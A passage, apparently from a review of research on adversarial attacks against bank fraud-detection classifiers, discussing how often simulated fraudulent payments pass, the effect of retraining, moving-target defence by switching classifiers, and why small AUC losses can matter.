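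In the simplest attack, with random amounts and times, 24% of payments passed when the researchers picked customers at random. When they picked the 100 customers with the highest predicted risk, up to 38% passed, and the average theft rose from €215 to €574. Choosing victims this way required the attacker to have monitored 1,921 accounts, which is much harder than buying card numbers. With the strongest attack, about 93% of payments passed even for customers picked at random, so choosing victims added little.

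The researchers suggest extra authentication, human review or lower thresholds for the most vulnerable customers. These checks would make attacks harder for criminals who can choose among many accounts. They would also inconvenience honest customers who spend irregularly, and a bank should estimate how many more alerts those customers would get before it changes the threshold.

### A stable target

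Retraining makes an attacker's knowledge of the classifier outdated, but only as fast as the labels arrive. In the Coinbase test, each weekly update could use only outcomes from at least two weeks earlier. When 206 similar low-value frauds arrived in one week, a classifier with regular retraining caught only 9.2 percentage points more of them than one that was never retrained. The language model, which compared each payment with the customer's recent ones, caught 38.4 points more without any retraining. It also blocked slightly more payments, but Tan and colleagues report that the comparison held when the systems had the same 6% budget.

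A bank can change its classifier without waiting for labels by switching between several it has already trained, which researchers call moving target defence. In *RESONANT*, Abdel Messih, Cody and colleagues (2024) simulated a game in which a fraudster and a bank take turns, and used reinforcement learning to decide when the bank should switch. They report that this did up to twice as well as a fixed classifier or random switching, both in AUC and in the attacker's success rate. AUC can't exceed 1, so a doubling would mean that the weaker defence scored 0.5 or less, no better than guessing. The largest gains therefore probably come from cases where the simulated attacker had completely beaten the alternative. Real fraudsters also get slower and less reliable feedback than the simulated one.

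A bank that switches between classifiers will sometimes use one that isn't its best. *Moving Target Defense in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2025 abstract, simulates the resulting loss in performance using 80 million real transactions and different fraud rates, label delays and speeds of attack. Several well-tuned classifiers performed almost equally well, and switching among them often lowered AUC by less than 2%. The gains from switching outweighed the loss under harsher attacks, particularly when the attacker needed a long time to learn. That fits the 2018 finding that a simulated thief captured less money when the bank changed its threshold more often.

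A 2% loss in AUC could still be serious for a bank. AUC averages the share of fraud caught over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, and the rates below 1%, where banks operate, contribute at most 0.01 to the total. A fall from 0.95 to 0.931 is nearly twice that, so the classifier could be failing completely at the bank's own threshold. The measure that Melo and colleagues used would show whether it is.

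Switching also works only if the classifiers have different weaknesses and none is much weaker than the rest. Suppose a bank sends each payment with equal probability to the neural network or the random forest from the reinforcement learning test. A thief who keeps making the payments that pass the network 97% of the time would get at least 48% through, even if the forest stopped every payment sent to it. The agent got only 28% through against the forest alone. The bank could instead score every payment with both models and decline it if either score is too high. That would be at least as strict as the forest alone, but honest customers would face the false alarms of both models.
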